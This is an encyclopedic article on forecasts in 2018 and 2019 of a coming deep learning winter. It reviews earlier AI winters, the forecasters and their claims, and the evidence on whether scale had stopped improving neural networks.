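# Predictions of an imminent deep learning winter in 2018 and 2019

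## What an AI winter is, and where deep learning stood in 2018

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. Most accounts count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. In 2018 and 2019, a number of researchers, bloggers and journalists predicted a third. Most of the progress in AI since 2012 had come from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on data. Those predicting a winter argued that this method was reaching its limits and that disappointment, above all over self-driving cars, would cause funding to fall.

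### Where the term comes from

The phrase "AI winter" came into use around 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the "dark ages" that might lie ahead. In the panel's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Roger Schank of Yale worried about big business. He said large companies were filling AI groups with people who had read a book or two. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, who ranked well above the officials who paid for research. Popular histories credit Schank and Marvin Minsky of MIT with a different warning, of a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. The transcript does not contain this warning. Minsky was not on the panel, and Schank called the press "completely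 and utterly irrelevant". The chain reaction is still a useful definition of an AI winter, because it distinguishes pessimism from the loss of funding that does the damage.

The idea of a winter came from the chairman, Drew McDermott, also of Yale. In his worst case, the Pentagon's big computing programme collapses within five years as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Japanese government gets out of computing, every start-up fails, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He thought this unlikely. Other speakers expected milder outcomes. Ron Ohlander, who funded research at the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shakeout among companies but steady government funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State foresaw an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks without bursting. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*, a blog post published on Christmas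 Day 2019, compared much of the discussion to something written 35 years later.

### The winters of the 1970s and 1980s

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, credits such statements with winning over the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which became the main funder of American AI. By the early 1970s the promised machines had not appeared and ARPA was cutting its grants. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, recalled that colleagues promised more in each new proposal because they felt they could not promise less than in the last one.

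In Britain, the Science Research Council funded AI research, and it asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to people. His survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots. He saw respectable progress in automation and in the models, but little reason to fund the bridge. Funding for basic AI research in Britain then quickly disappeared, as Bushell (2025) recounts in *Brain boxes*. Technical disappointment was only part of the reason, since Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the Council had steered Lighthill before he began.

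Many AI programs of Lighthill's time searched through possible sequences of steps. If every step offers ten choices, a plan of *n* steps has 10ⁿ variants, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. In a passage that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this explosion in the number of variants was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Sceptics about deep learning later made a similar complaint about bigger networks.

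Whether the 1970s were an AI winter is disputed. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that they were not. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 when the Lighthill report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The funding cuts hit a handful of famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. The cuts also had a political cause, since Congress in 1973 barred ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance. Membership figures cannot show that funding held up, but a winter also requires interest to fall, and interest plainly rose. The label fits British basic research and perhaps a few American laboratories, but it fits the field as a whole badly. Anyone reasoning from a regular cycle in 2018 therefore had one clear precedent instead of two.

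That precedent is the 1980s, when the promise lay in expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules engineers had drawn from interviews with human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into working configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and the company estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. When Japan announced a $500 million "Fifth Generation" computing project, the Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum presented it to Americans as an economic threat. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar programme whose test cases included a self-driving vehicle. Companies also invested, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone.

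The markets for Lisp workstations and expert systems then collapsed. Start-ups had been selling expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. From 1987 customers switched to general-purpose machines from firms such as Sun, which did the same work for far less. Expert systems needed more specialist staff than most companies could support. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and the systems around them, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. DARPA had already abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999, according to Haigh's later Communications of the ACM column, *Between the Booms*. Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario had largely come true, including the failure of autonomous vehicles.

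### Deep learning by 2018

A neural network is made of connected arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next units. Training means repeatedly giving the network an example, comparing its output with the right answer, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. An early neural network, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of the late 1950s, took its input from a 400-pixel camera and had one layer of 512 adjustable weights.

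Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 how little a single layer can recognise. Extra layers remove the limit but make it hard to tell which of the weights in the middle caused a wrong output. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated in 1986, solves this problem by working backwards from the error, layer by layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers between input and output. The method needed a great deal of data and computing power, and neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, as Haigh notes.

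That changed in 2012, when Hinton and two students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained AlexNet, an eight-layer network, on 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet. In that year's ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses, chosen from 1,000 categories, at what each picture showed. AlexNet missed on 15.3% of the pictures and the runner-up on 26.2%. ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. A benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system will perform on different kinds of questions, and it is no longer useful for comparing good systems once they make few errors. By 2017 the contest's winner was missing on fewer than 3% of the pictures.

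Training AlexNet took a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, by a simple estimate. This total is called the model's training compute. Classifying one picture takes about 0.7 billion multiplications, each with an addition, or 1.4 billion operations. Learning from the picture takes roughly three times as many because of the backward pass, and AlexNet went through its 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times. Two graphics processors, chips designed for video games, did the training in five or six days.

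The other landmark was AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. One network first learned to guess an expert's next move from some 30 million positions in human games. It then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves of won games more likely. Another network learned to estimate from a position who would win, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead during play. Go suits this method unusually well because it has a combination of features that is rare outside games: the rules are exact, the score is indisputable, and a computer can play millions of games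 without hurting anyone.

By 2018 deep learning had beaten older methods at recognising images and speech and had mastered Go, but many of the products sold on its reputation lagged behind. The programmer Tom MacWright, in his February 2018 essay *Remember the winter*, gave Facebook's assistant M as an example. Software was supposed to gradually replace the contract workers who answered users' requests, but automation reached only 30%. Janis Stöckle, in HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019), cited a study in which four out of ten European "AI start-ups" used no AI built on large amounts of data. MacWright also quoted the researchers Richard Socher and Andrew Ng, who expected no new winter because AI was already valuable in products such as web search.

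### Plateau, wall, hype correction, winter

Some of the people who spoke of a coming winter meant something much milder than a collapse in funding. Stöckle thought a winter might be a chance "to bring the debate back down to earth". MacWright liked another writer's remark that the next winter would be Californian, not Canadian. People were making at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

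A plateau is a slowdown in technical progress, whatever happens to funding, and can be seen in what new systems can do. A wall is a limit that a method cannot pass with more data and computing power, or that would be too expensive to pass. Finding one requires building the larger system, or at least working out its cost. A hype correction is a fall in inflated expectations or prices that leaves research and its funding largely intact. A winter involves funding cuts that last for years.

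None of these guarantees the next. Researchers who hit a wall may find another method before progress slows. Funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to any technical limit, as some of ARPA's did in 1973. Senator lists three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, which brings a winter; realism, in which the bubble deflates slowly; and "explosion", in which the boom proves justified. His list covers hype correction and winter but not plateau or wall, because he is classifying what happens to enthusiasm, and a technology can stall while enthusiasm grows.

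Something like that was happening in 1984, if Schank was right. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for research than there were researchers to spend it on. A former student had complained to him that the conference had no content. Schank saw fewer people working on the hard problems while the rest left to build products. These are anecdotes from a man with a point to make, but if they were accurate, research had reached a plateau in 1984 while funding was still rising, and anyone who announced that a winter had arrived would have been wrong for about three years. The winter that followed would not make the announcement correct, but it suggests that a plateau hidden by a boom is worth worrying about.

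The internet after 2000 presents the opposite problem. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Venture capital for internet companies also shrank, and a founder looking for money in 2001 could reasonably have called it a winter. But internet use kept growing, research continued, and Senator counts the internet as a boom that succeeded after "growing pains". By the definitions used here, it was a severe hype correction. The difference is one of degree. If public and corporate research funding had also dried up and stayed low, the same fall in share prices would have been part of a winter.

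### The argument in five premises

No single forecaster in 2018 or 2019 set out the whole case in this form, but put together it runs as follows:

1. Making networks larger and giving them more data no longer helps much.
2. Reinforcement learning has stalled, and its victories in games do not carry over to practical work.
3. Self-driving cars, the application with the most money and publicity behind it, will fail to arrive as promised.
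4. The larger experiments that might restore progress cost more than anyone can pay.
5. Disappointed investors will leave, and funding for research will collapse.

Premises 1 and 4 both describe a limit on progress, one technical and one financial, and the argument can still hold if either one is false. Premise 2 claims that progress in one branch of the field has plateaued. Premise 3 adds public disappointment. All four could be true without a winter, which depends on premise 5.

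John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, the designer of XCON, questioned that step at the 1984 panel. He went through four kinds of false expectation that customers might hold about AI and could not see why disappointment in any of them should make researchers lose their funding. He thought people would simply become better informed. Customers did become better informed within a few years, but by then the funding had also gone.

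## Who predicted a winter, and what exactly they predicted

Very few people in 2018 and 2019 predicted a full AI winter, meaning a collapse in funding that lasts for years. More people expected progress to slow or enthusiasm to cool, but journalists often put all of these predictions under the same headline. Much of the coverage drew on a single blog post.

### Piekniewski's crash

Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, made the firmest of the forecasts in his post *AI winter is well on its way*, published on 28 May 2018. He argued that extra computing power was bringing little improvement, that the famous results in games did not carry over to the real world, and that self-driving cars were exposing the weakness of the whole approach. He also looked for signs that insiders were losing faith, which he called "body language".

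Piekniewski argued, for example, that leading researchers had gone quiet on Twitter. Andrew Ng, a prominent champion of deep learning, had posted 0.802 tweets a day in 2016, 0.668 in 2017 and 0.263 in 2018 up to 24 May. This is weak evidence, because the 2018 figure rests on about 38 tweets by one man, and Ng had posted only 0.320 a day in 2015, in the middle of the boom, before more than doubling his rate the following year. Piekniewski later gave a simpler explanation for the silence when he remarked that Ng was busy building a "swarm of startup companies". Ng was founding AI companies, which suggests he had not lost faith in AI.

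Piekniewski also noticed that prominent researchers were meeting government officials in Canada and France, he believed to secure future grants. Yann LeCun had stepped down as Facebook's head of research to become its chief AI scientist. Piekniewski inferred that Google and Facebook were slowly losing interest in this kind of research. But LeCun had stayed at Facebook, and governments having money to offer is an odd sign of a coming winter, since governments made the funding cuts of the 1970s.

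Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to happen sooner or later, though nobody can name the day. He saw signs of a huge decline in deep learning, and probably in AI generally. He did not know how deep the winter would be or what would follow, but he was fairly sure it was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later".

The post drew well over 100,000 views in nine days and nearly 250,000 by late October. According to Piekniewski, Bloomberg, Forbes, Politico and the BBC picked it up. The technology site VentureBeat reprinted almost all of it as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), in slightly milder language. For example, the reprint called Ng's claims "grand" instead of "outrageous".

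On 6 June, Piekniewski corrected the many readers who had taken him to mean that the hype was fading. He wrote that it was doing very well but was cracking underneath. He expected each death caused by a self-driving car, and each start-up that quietly folded, to halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. Existing investors would keep promoting AI while they looked for someone to buy their stakes. The winter would become official only when the buyers ran out, long after seed financing, the first money that a start-up raises, had dried up.

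This account makes the forecast easier to check, because seed financing should fall well before the headlines change. He presumably meant the halving loosely, since taken literally, ten deaths or failures would leave fewer than one investor in a thousand. A more serious problem is that he calls hype a "lagging indicator", one that turns only after the underlying trend has turned. If crowded conferences and glowing press coverage are normal just before a crash, they cannot count against his prediction. When tickets for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sold out within minutes that autumn, Piekniewski (2018) wrote in a follow-up post, *AI winter*, that this did not contradict anything he had said.

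The main objection to Piekniewski's May post was that AI now had profitable uses. He replied that current profits do not matter, because a winter comes when returns fall short of what investors expected, and the heaviest investment had gone into self-driving cars, the application he thought least likely to work. He is right about the general point. In the 1980s, the market for expert systems collapsed even though one of them, XCON, had paid off handsomely. But the argument applies less to companies that can fund research from other profits, because they do not need to raise money by selling shares. Piekniewski himself expected Google to continue its self-driving project for another ten years, at a massive loss if necessary, unless one of its cars killed somebody.

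In late October 2018, Piekniewski thought it would "take a while before this bubble finally deflates", but by May 2019 he wrote in *AI circus, mid 2019 update* (Piekniewski, 2019) that the bubble "is bursting". In the same post, he still congratulated Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun on winning the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and said deep learning was well worth the award.

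### Forecasts with a deadline

Other forecasters named a period but said much less about what would happen in it. On 1 December 2018, Thomas Nield (2018) asked in a chat channel for programmers who else believed that "the second AI winter" was coming, and added "I'm forecasting 2-5 years", which places its start between December 2020 and December 2023. His only evidence was a link to a critique of deep learning by Gary Marcus of New York University, and he did not mention funding. The exchange prompted him to write an article, and in January 2019 Nield (2019) announced its publication on the website Towards Data Science. Its title, "Is Deep Learning Already Hitting its Limitations?", is about whether deep learning was hitting a wall, which is a separate question from whether a wall would lead to a winter.

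The prediction with the shortest timeframe was second-hand. In late 2018, the computer scientist Philippe Fournier-Viger recalled in *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?* a conference conversation with a top researcher, whom he did not name. The researcher, who had many contacts in industry, said that many companies saw no return on their AI projects, and he thought a winter could come within six months.

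Fournier-Viger was more cautious. He agreed that funding would disappear if companies could not earn back what they spent on expensive AI specialists, and he thought models that could write sensible text or hold a real conversation were still very far off. But he thought the next few years might bring a "soft winter", in which interest would fall, though AI's usefulness would keep it from vanishing. He did not say how far funding would fall, so his "soft winter" could mean no more than a correction of the hype.

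The investor Peter McCluskey was the only one of these forecasters to give odds. In *Another AI Winter?* (Bayesian Investor, 22 December 2019), he asked whether AI as a whole would decline over the next five years or so, and gave a 10% chance of a clear yes, a 40% chance of a clear no and a 50% chance of an ambiguous answer. He guessed that one small bubble had already peaked, among companies looking into AI with no idea what to do with it. He was also willing to bet that researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019. Microsoft's recent $1 billion investment in the AI laboratory OpenAI confused him because it did not fit any pattern he knew.

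McCluskey was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that the boom was not very different from earlier ones. McCluskey reported that Hanson had predicted a 20% fall in DeepMind's workforce within a year, but later added a note that this was not exactly what Hanson had predicted. McCluskey himself guessed that DeepMind would grow more slowly but not shrink.

### Brooks's table

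The most carefully dated predictions are older than all of these. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, published them on 1 January 2018, after more than forty years in the field. He wanted readers to be able to hold him to what he said, and he set the horizon at 2050, when he would be 95. "No earlier than" a year means that he expected the event in that year or later, if at all. "By" a year means that he expected it to have happened by then. These are his entries for AI and robotics, in shortened wording:

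| Prediction | Date | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Academic rumblings about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Opinion |
| Technical press starts reporting the limits of deep learning, and of reinforcement learning in games | By 2018 | Opinion |
| Popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Opinion |
| Venture capitalists realise that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off | No earlier than 2021 | Opinion |
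| Press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's three laws as measures of progress | No earlier than 2022 | Opinion |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Opinion, in part |
| Conversational agent that keeps long-term context and does not fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory no earlier than 2023, deployed 2025 | Machines |
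| Robot that carries a parcel from the vehicle into the house | Laboratory no earlier than 2025, deployed no earlier than 2028 | Machines |
| Robot that can get around almost any American home | Laboratory no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Machines |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Machines |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Machines |
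| AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Machines |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Machines |
| Robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Machines |

Nearly all of Brooks's predictions that bear on a winter are about opinion. He wrote that some of his predictions concerned the public perception of AI, because that perception had changed more than anything else in the field in three years. His prediction about the popular press comes true when journalists write that deep learning is finished, even if they are mistaken.

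The entry on venture capitalists is weaker than it looks, because a "no earlier than" date can only be wrong if the event comes too soon. Brooks would still have been right if investors had never learned to ask for more than deep learning. He admitted that he was being a little cynical and that nobody could know exactly when such a change happened. Investors who did ask for more could also have kept investing, and no entry in the table predicts a fall in funding.

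In the comments, a reader whom Brooks addressed as Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning would not go away, any more than the idea of the heat engine went away with the steam engine. Brooks replied that he had not meant to suggest it would. He said the new techniques were here to stay, but the "hype bubble around them" would burst, and he expected another to form around something else within a few years. He was predicting a hype correction followed by a new boom, which is almost the opposite of a winter.

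### How the press spread the idea

Popular Science brought the idea to a wide public in August 2018 with *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. Eleanor Cummins wrote in the article that some scientists "remain convinced winter is coming again", but Piekniewski was the only critic she named who had forecast one. She cited Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, for his doubt that self-driving cars would be safe enough to launch in the early 2020s, and LeCun for a remark about the causes of past winters.

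*AI Winter Is Coming*, published on the website Mind Matters in November 2018, quoted Cummins at length. In it Brendan Dixon, a software architect who had built an expert system at IBM in the 1980s, asked whether AI was heading for another winter and, despite the headline, answered "I don't believe so". He thought the field was nearing the limits of what data and computing power could do, but some products worked, and he expected people to keep paying for those.

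Other headlines used a question mark or a "may". In January 2019 Karen Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review that the era of deep learning may come to an end (*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, 2019). This is close to the wording in Brooks's table, but another method could replace deep learning without any loss of funding. In March Forbes asked whether AI was headed for another winter. The University of Waterloo's web notice of that article, *Is AI Headed For Another Winter?* (2019), added that things were "much different nowadays", with AI a strategic priority at Facebook, Google and Microsoft. In December Mind Matters (2019) cited a Wired report as a sign that pessimism was spreading. In that report, Facebook's director of AI expected ever-larger systems to hit a wall.

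The number of articles is therefore a poor guide to the number of forecasters. Piekniewski still treated the attention as evidence. In his October update he took the popularity of his post as near-proof that something was going on behind the scenes, and read the growing number of sceptical articles as a step towards disillusionment. This reasoning was partly circular, because some of those articles were about his post, but others reported news that did not depend on talk of a winter. Reuters, for instance, had interviewed 17 employees, executives and outside experts about delays at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit.

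### An autumn instead

Some researchers expected the excitement to fade and welcomed the prospect. In April 2019 Jeff Bigham, who directed a programme in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon, predicted an "AI autumn". The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019) quotes him as saying that hype was "deflating all around us" and would leave a "rich harvest" of practical work. He expected the most important people in technology to be those who could apply machine learning to real human problems, and he advised them to study human-computer interaction, his own field.

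The metaphor returned in January 2020, when the BBC published Sam Shead's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, told Shead that he liked the term "AI autumn", and several others agreed. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University spoke of "a general feeling of plateau". Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research sensed a transition to "a new phase", and Marcus said that existing techniques could advance the field only so far. Bengio blamed some of the hype of the 2010s on companies that had an interest in exaggerating.

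Rieser described a plateau, and Marcus described something like a wall. Catherine Breslin, a former Amazon AI researcher, hoped for a more measured view of what AI could do, which would be a hype correction. Nobody Shead named forecast a collapse in funding. Some researchers told him it would be wrong to call the new phase a winter, because billions were going into AI and more breakthroughs were likely. His headline still included "AI winter", and within the month Mind Matters (2020) relayed the article to its readers, commenting that deep learning systems would endure as flexible pattern matchers.

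In a panel discussion that AIhub (2020) published in March 2020, the roboticist Oskar von Stryk pointed out that "AI winter" could mean a cooling of overheated expectations, a fall in funding or a lack of progress. Steve Hanson of Rutgers replied that it usually meant funding drying up "in all directions", and that the sign to watch for was a fall in government money. By that test, researchers' courtship of governments was a sign against a winter, although Piekniewski had taken it as a symptom of decline.

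### Those who expected no winter

The fullest contemporary denial that a winter was imminent appeared in The Batch, the newsletter of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, in its Halloween issue of 30 October 2019. *AI Winter Sets In* presents the winter as one of several horror stories, rates how frightened readers should be, and describes how a winter might begin. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70% more than in 2017. If major AI companies reported very poor earnings, the press could turn from cheerful to hostile and the public would follow. DeepMind had already cost its parent, Alphabet, $570 million as of 2018, and some observers feared that this might foreshadow a wider loss of confidence.

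The newsletter concluded that the climate "shows little sign of impending winter". Technical leaders knew the shortcomings of deep learning and were working on them. AI was generating significant revenue, which could pay for further investment. Research also depended less than ever on governments and institutions, so a cut like the one that hurt British AI in the 1970s would matter less.

The argument from revenue directly counters Piekniewski's claim that revenue is irrelevant if expectations are high enough. The Batch argued that revenue keeps investment from collapsing, because a company that earns money from AI has a reason to go on developing it even after speculators leave. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on who is paying. Start-ups that live on venture capital are exposed to disappointed expectations, while large firms with profitable products are much less so.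 Independence from government is a more doubtful reason to expect investment to last, because companies supplied much of the money in the boom of the 1980s and they withdrew it too.

At the AIhub panel, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University described how companies might withdraw their funding again. A colleague in industry had told him that Google's quick success with speech recognition was misleading, because its engineers had 20 years of experience with speech and could add deep learning to software they already had. When managers then asked for something like a self-driving car, the engineers had neither the experience nor the software, and the colleague wondered whether the funding would last long enough for them to succeed. The panel was otherwise calm. Michael Littman of Brown University said that he had been more worried before, and that the large-scale use of AI protected against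 the worst outcomes. Carles Sierra, of Spain's national research council, saw "no expectation of a winter" in Europe, because politicians there were preparing to regulate AI and would not do so if it were irrelevant.

The clearest optimists in the BBC article had ties to DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its vice president of research, expected renewed efforts in the 2020s to make AI systems more general, partly by building on methods that had already succeeded. Neil Lawrence, who had left Amazon for a DeepMind-funded chair at Cambridge, thought the industry was still in its "wonder years". Both men had an obvious stake in continued funding, as did Ng with his start-ups. The sceptics had stakes too. In a May 2018 post, Piekniewski called for a new paradigm and proposed his own architecture as the first step.

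| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Deadline | Funding collapse predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski | May 2018 | A winter is almost certain, "perhaps sooner rather than later" | None | Yes |
| Unnamed researcher, in Fournier-Viger | Late 2018 | A winter could come because companies see no return | As early as six months | Implied |
| Nield | December 2018 | A "second AI winter" is coming | Two to five years | Not stated |
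| Fournier-Viger | Late 2018 | Perhaps a "soft winter" | Next few years | Only a partial fall |
| McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor | December 2019 | 10% chance of a clear overall decline in AI | About five years | Thought unlikely |
| Brooks | January 2018 | The press declares deep learning over; the hype moves to something new | By 2020 for the press; 2023 to 2027 for the "next big thing" | No |
| Bigham, in The Next Web | April 2019 | An "AI autumn" with a harvest of useful work | None | No |
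| Sharkey, Rieser and Hofmann, in the BBC article | January 2020 | An "AI autumn", a plateau or a new phase | None | No |
| The Batch, in *AI Winter Sets In* | October 2019 | Little sign of a winter | None | No |
| Kavukcuoglu, in the BBC article | January 2020 | Renewed work on more general AI | The 2020s | No |

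## Whether deep learning had stopped gaining from scale

Filip Piekniewski relied on a single chart to argue that larger networks no longer helped much. OpenAI had published it on 16 May 2018, twelve days before his post, to show how fast the training compute behind well-known AI results was growing. Piekniewski took the chart as an advertisement for how well deep learning scales, but thought it indicated "the exact opposite".

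### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's study *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", covers selected results since 2012 that used a lot of compute for their time. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations directly, using the same arithmetic that gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlexNet they could use both methods, which gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The researchers aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

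An error of that size is small compared with the growth OpenAI found. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, took about 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown roughly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months. In an addendum covering the years back to 1959, OpenAI found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, and that the earlier AI winters had barely affected the trend.

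These are OpenAI's estimates for some of the systems, with the multiples worked out from them:

| System | Task | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classification | 0.0058 | 1 |
| Transformer | Translation | 0.089 | 15 |
| VGG | Image classification | 0.098 | 17 |
| ResNet | Image classification | 0.117 | 20 |
| Xception | Image classification | 5.0 | 860 |
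| Neural machine translation | Translation | 79 | 14,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | About 1,700 | 300,000 |

The chart plots compute against time and has no axis for performance, so it can't be used alone to judge how much the extra compute improved performance. OpenAI wrote that in many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". Piekniewski relied on his own view of the performance and reached a different conclusion.

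### Piekniewski's reading of the chart

Piekniewski began with the slogan that deep learning scales almost effortlessly. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, and he supposed that by 2018 some models had a thousand times as many. He asked whether they were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred, and thought that in image classification they plainly were not. VGG and ResNet had levelled off at about ten times AlexNet's compute, and Xception, which used more, did only slightly better. He thought image classification had saturated at about 100 times AlexNet's compute. Translation programs used all the compute that the big search companies could give them, and he still thought Google's translations were bad, though arguably better than before.

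The highest points on the chart were game-playing systems that learned by reward. Much of their compute went into playing the games, which generated their training data. Piekniewski concluded that additional compute "does not buy much" without about ten times more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much. His answer to whether researchers could train an AlexNet a thousand times bigger and get qualitatively better results was "Apparently not", but he did not name anyone who had tried.

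His figure of 100 is imprecise. OpenAI estimated that ResNet used about 20 times as much compute as AlexNet, and Xception about 860 times as much. If anything, the correction strengthens his argument about poor returns, because Xception used some 40 times as much compute as ResNet for a slight gain. His argument is weaker where he judged scale by a benchmark that left little room for improvement and assumed that only games had enough data.

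### Marcus and Chollet

Like Piekniewski, Marcus thought that deep learning was running out of room to improve. In January 2018 he had already listed ten limits in *Deep Learning* (Marcus 2018). He wrote that deep learning needs huge numbers of examples, transfers poorly to situations that differ slightly from its training, has no natural way to represent nested structure such as clauses within a sentence, and struggles with inferences that a text does not spell out. He also wrote that it is opaque, makes little use of existing knowledge, does not distinguish causes from correlations, and presumes a stable world. Its answers often cannot be trusted, he argued, and engineers find it hard to build dependable systems with it.

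Marcus traced many of these problems to a weakness he had demonstrated in 1997, which was that networks could fill gaps between their training examples but could not go beyond them. He had trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for instance. He saw the same weakness in newer systems. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen networks fell from 75% to 36%.

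This claim is about a limit on what deep learning could do more than a levelling-off of its gains. If Marcus was right, networks of the same kind would go on failing outside their training data however large they became. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", but also that it was unlikely to disappear and should not. He warned that excessive hype risked bringing on a winter, and that if driverless cars disappointed as chatbots had, "the whole field of AI could be in for a sharp downturn", in funding as well as popularity.

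In December 2017 François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the deep learning library Keras, said that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory", a remark Marcus used to open his paper. In a 2018 tweet that Piekniewski reproduced that October, Chollet wrote that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, yet progress as he saw it was "the slowest in 5 years". Chollet was well placed to judge, but he was giving an impression, without measurements. His earlier remark is easier to defend because it covers only vision and speech. Deep learning had already had its big successes in those fields, so slower gains there were weak evidence about fields where the breakthrough had not yet come.

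### Old tests with new pictures

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers had been tuning networks against the same 10,000 test pictures for almost ten years, so high scores might have reflected tuning to those pictures more than an ability to classify new ones. In June 2018, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by building a new test set as similar to the old one as possible. The original pictures came from a larger collection that sorted images by keyword, so the team took about 2,000 unused pictures from the same keywords in matching proportions. One researcher chose the candidates, another threw out unclear ones, and the team removed near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until they had finished collecting them.

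All 30 classifiers did worse on the new set. VGG and ResNet networks dropped from about 93% accuracy to about 85%, and the best network dropped from 97% to 93%. The better classifiers lost fewer points, and the best network's lead over a standard ResNet grew from four points to eight. But the error rates of some of the strongest networks tripled on the new pictures, while those of VGG and ResNet roughly doubled.

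Two days after the study appeared, Piekniewski cited it as a case of "data snooping", in which repeated use of the same test data makes results look better than they are. Recht and colleagues had concluded that data snooping probably did not cause the drop in accuracy. If networks had merely adapted to the old pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had had the most chances to adapt them, but they lost the least. The team instead blamed brittleness, because even slight differences between two sets of ordinary photographs lowered the networks' accuracy. Brittleness matters a great deal for classifiers used in cars, but it does not show that progress had stopped.

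The team then repeated the exercise with 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. With one guess per picture, the best classifier fell from 83% to 72%. With five guesses it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The ranking of the models again hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

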